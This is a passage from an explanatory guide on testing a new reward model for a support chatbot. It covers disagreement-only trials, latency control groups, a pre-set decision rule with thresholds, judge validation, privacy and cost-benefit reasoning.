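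A live trial can waste most of its traffic if the old and new systems usually give the same output. In *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, slides on the Booking.com study, Motohashi (2019) describes a model with 80% accuracy and a successor that corrects half of the first model's errors but adds new errors in 5% of cases. The two differ in only 15% of cases. Booking.com therefore compares only customers for whom the models' outputs differ.

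Analysing only the cases where the old and new reward models choose different replies can greatly reduce the number of cases a test needs. Suppose a company resolves 70% of support cases, and the new model raises this by 4 percentage points in the 15% of cases where the choices differ. Averaged over all cases, the improvement is only 0.6 points, and detecting it would take about 91,000 cases in each group. If the company analyses only the cases where the choices differ, it needs about 2,060 of them per group, which it can find among roughly 13,700 cases per group. Both groups have to run both reward models so that the company knows which cases to include.

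The delay from extra computing can put customers off. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% in conversion, the rate at which visitors book. Its trials can therefore include three groups: one for which the model doesn't run, one for which it runs but has no visible effect, and one that sees its output. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the delay, and comparing the last two shows the benefit of the output. Best-of-16 requires 16 drafts per message, so a support desk would need this comparison too.

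The main outcome should be hard to improve with a flattering or false reply. For the booking company, it could be the share of cases that stay closed for two weeks without another message, phone call or complaint. Same-day thumbs-up ratings would be less suitable because the false refund promise would score well on them.

### A decision rule written in advance

A written rule makes it harder to explain away a bad result, provided the team agrees on it before anyone sees the scores. GitHub set such a rule when it tried to reduce false alarms in secret scanning. A version could advance only if recall, the share of real secrets it caught, stayed within a preset limit and its speed, cost and reliability were acceptable. The team cut false alarms by 95% on its offline dataset while staying within the recall limit, and treated this as grounds for a live experiment rather than as proof that the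 system would work in production.

Suppose the booking company decides that a new training method is worth its price only if it raises accuracy by 3 points. It chooses a pilot set large enough for an 80% chance of detecting that gain, which makes the standard error about 1.07 points. Its rule could read as follows:

1. Compare one version of the new method with an equally well-tuned baseline on the pilot set.
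2. If the measured gain is above 2.1 points, proceed to best-of-16 with 780 blind comparisons.
3. If the gain is below 0.9 points, stop.
4. If the gain is in between, repair one named fault and test once more on the second, unused test set. Stop unless the gain there is above 2.1 points.
5. After best-of-16, proceed to a live trial only if experts prefer the new choices significantly more often and false refund promises are no more common than before. If accuracy improved but the choices did not, use the one repair here, provided it is still available, and repeat the blind comparison on new messages.
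6. Fund the full investment only if the live trial shows a significant increase in cases that stay closed for two weeks, with no rise in wrongly paid refunds.

The two thresholds come from the 95% confidence interval, which extends 2.1 points on either side of the measured gain. The interval excludes zero when the measured gain is above 2.1 points, and it excludes a gain of 3 points when the measured gain is below 0.9. The table shows how often the first test on the pilot set would lead to each decision, in rounded percentages.

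| True gain | Proceed | Repair | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 17.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 points | 7% | 29% | 65% |
| 1.5 points | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 3 points | 80% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

Allowing one repair hardly weakens the rule. A useless method has a 2.5% chance of passing the accuracy test on its first attempt and a 17.5% chance of getting a second. If the repair leaves it useless, its total chance of passing is about 2.9%. With unlimited repairs on the same pairs, it would eventually pass.

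Fixing everything in advance has a drawback because, according to Ung and Sharma, people discover what they want from a system only by grading its outputs, so their criteria have to change along the way. Lyft began with ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, but nobody could tell from a helpfulness score of 0.5 what to fix. The team replaced the scores with pass-or-fail questions written with support experts, such as whether the chatbot handed a customer to a human too early or kept explaining for too long.

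The two positions are compatible if the team develops its criteria on one part of the pilot set and freezes them before it opens the test part. Ung and Sharma do something similar for automated judges. They label around 100 examples by hand, use some to write and improve the judge's prompt, and keep the rest for a final check. If the final check has 50 examples, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to catch a bad judge but too large to choose between two good ones.

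### Privacy, cost, delay and changing traffic

Real conversations contain names, travel plans and payment details, and a company may have no right to send them to outside annotators. Removing these details protects customers but can remove the information that explains a preference, such as the terms of a reservation. Airbnb avoided part of this problem by using agents who already had access to the cases as labellers. Even then, a company needs access limits, a deletion date and a lawful basis for training on the data. Where real data is unavailable, GitHub recommends using synthetic examples to fill gaps in a test, but not to replace data that resembles production.

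Whether the checks are worth their cost depends on how likely the method is to work. Suppose the full investment costs $1 million, a true 3-point gain would be worth $5 million, and anything less would be worth nothing. If the team thinks the method has a 30% chance of working, investing without any checks has an expected profit of $500,000. If it invests only when the pilot shows a gain above 2.1 points, the expected profit is about $940,000 before the cost of the checks, so the checks are worth running if they cost less than about $440,000.

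If the chance of success is 90%, investing immediately becomes the better choice. Its expected profit is $3.5 million, compared with about $2.9 million with the pilot, because the pilot would reject one in five methods that work. The team should then either use a larger pilot set or go straight to a live trial. However, a good toy result alone rarely justifies a 90% estimate.

Delay can also do harm, especially if a competitor is moving faster or the company's policies will soon change. But the first check takes only about a day, and agents can label pairs while engineers train the baselines. Interleaving can also shorten live tests. Wang, Gao and colleagues cite evidence that it is orders of magnitude more sensitive than ordinary randomised trials. A support desk could similarly show agents one suggestion from each system and record which they use, although this measures agents' preferences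 rather than customer outcomes.

A pilot can also be too small or too unlike later traffic. If it is too small to detect the gain the company needs, the team should record a result near zero as inconclusive rather than abandon the method. Even a large pilot becomes out of date if traffic changes. Refund questions in a quiet month, for example, may differ from those during an airline strike. Similarly, 40 agents on one messaging channel may not represent staff who answer live chats in other languages.

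The company can watch for such changes cheaply by repeating the unlabelled checks on new pairs each month. If the margins shrink, or the old and new reward models disagree much more often than in the pilot, agents should label a fresh sample. When the company retrains, it should include some of the older data. Zhao and colleagues found that training on a mix of old and new annotations, rather than on new ones alone, improved document search precision by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones.
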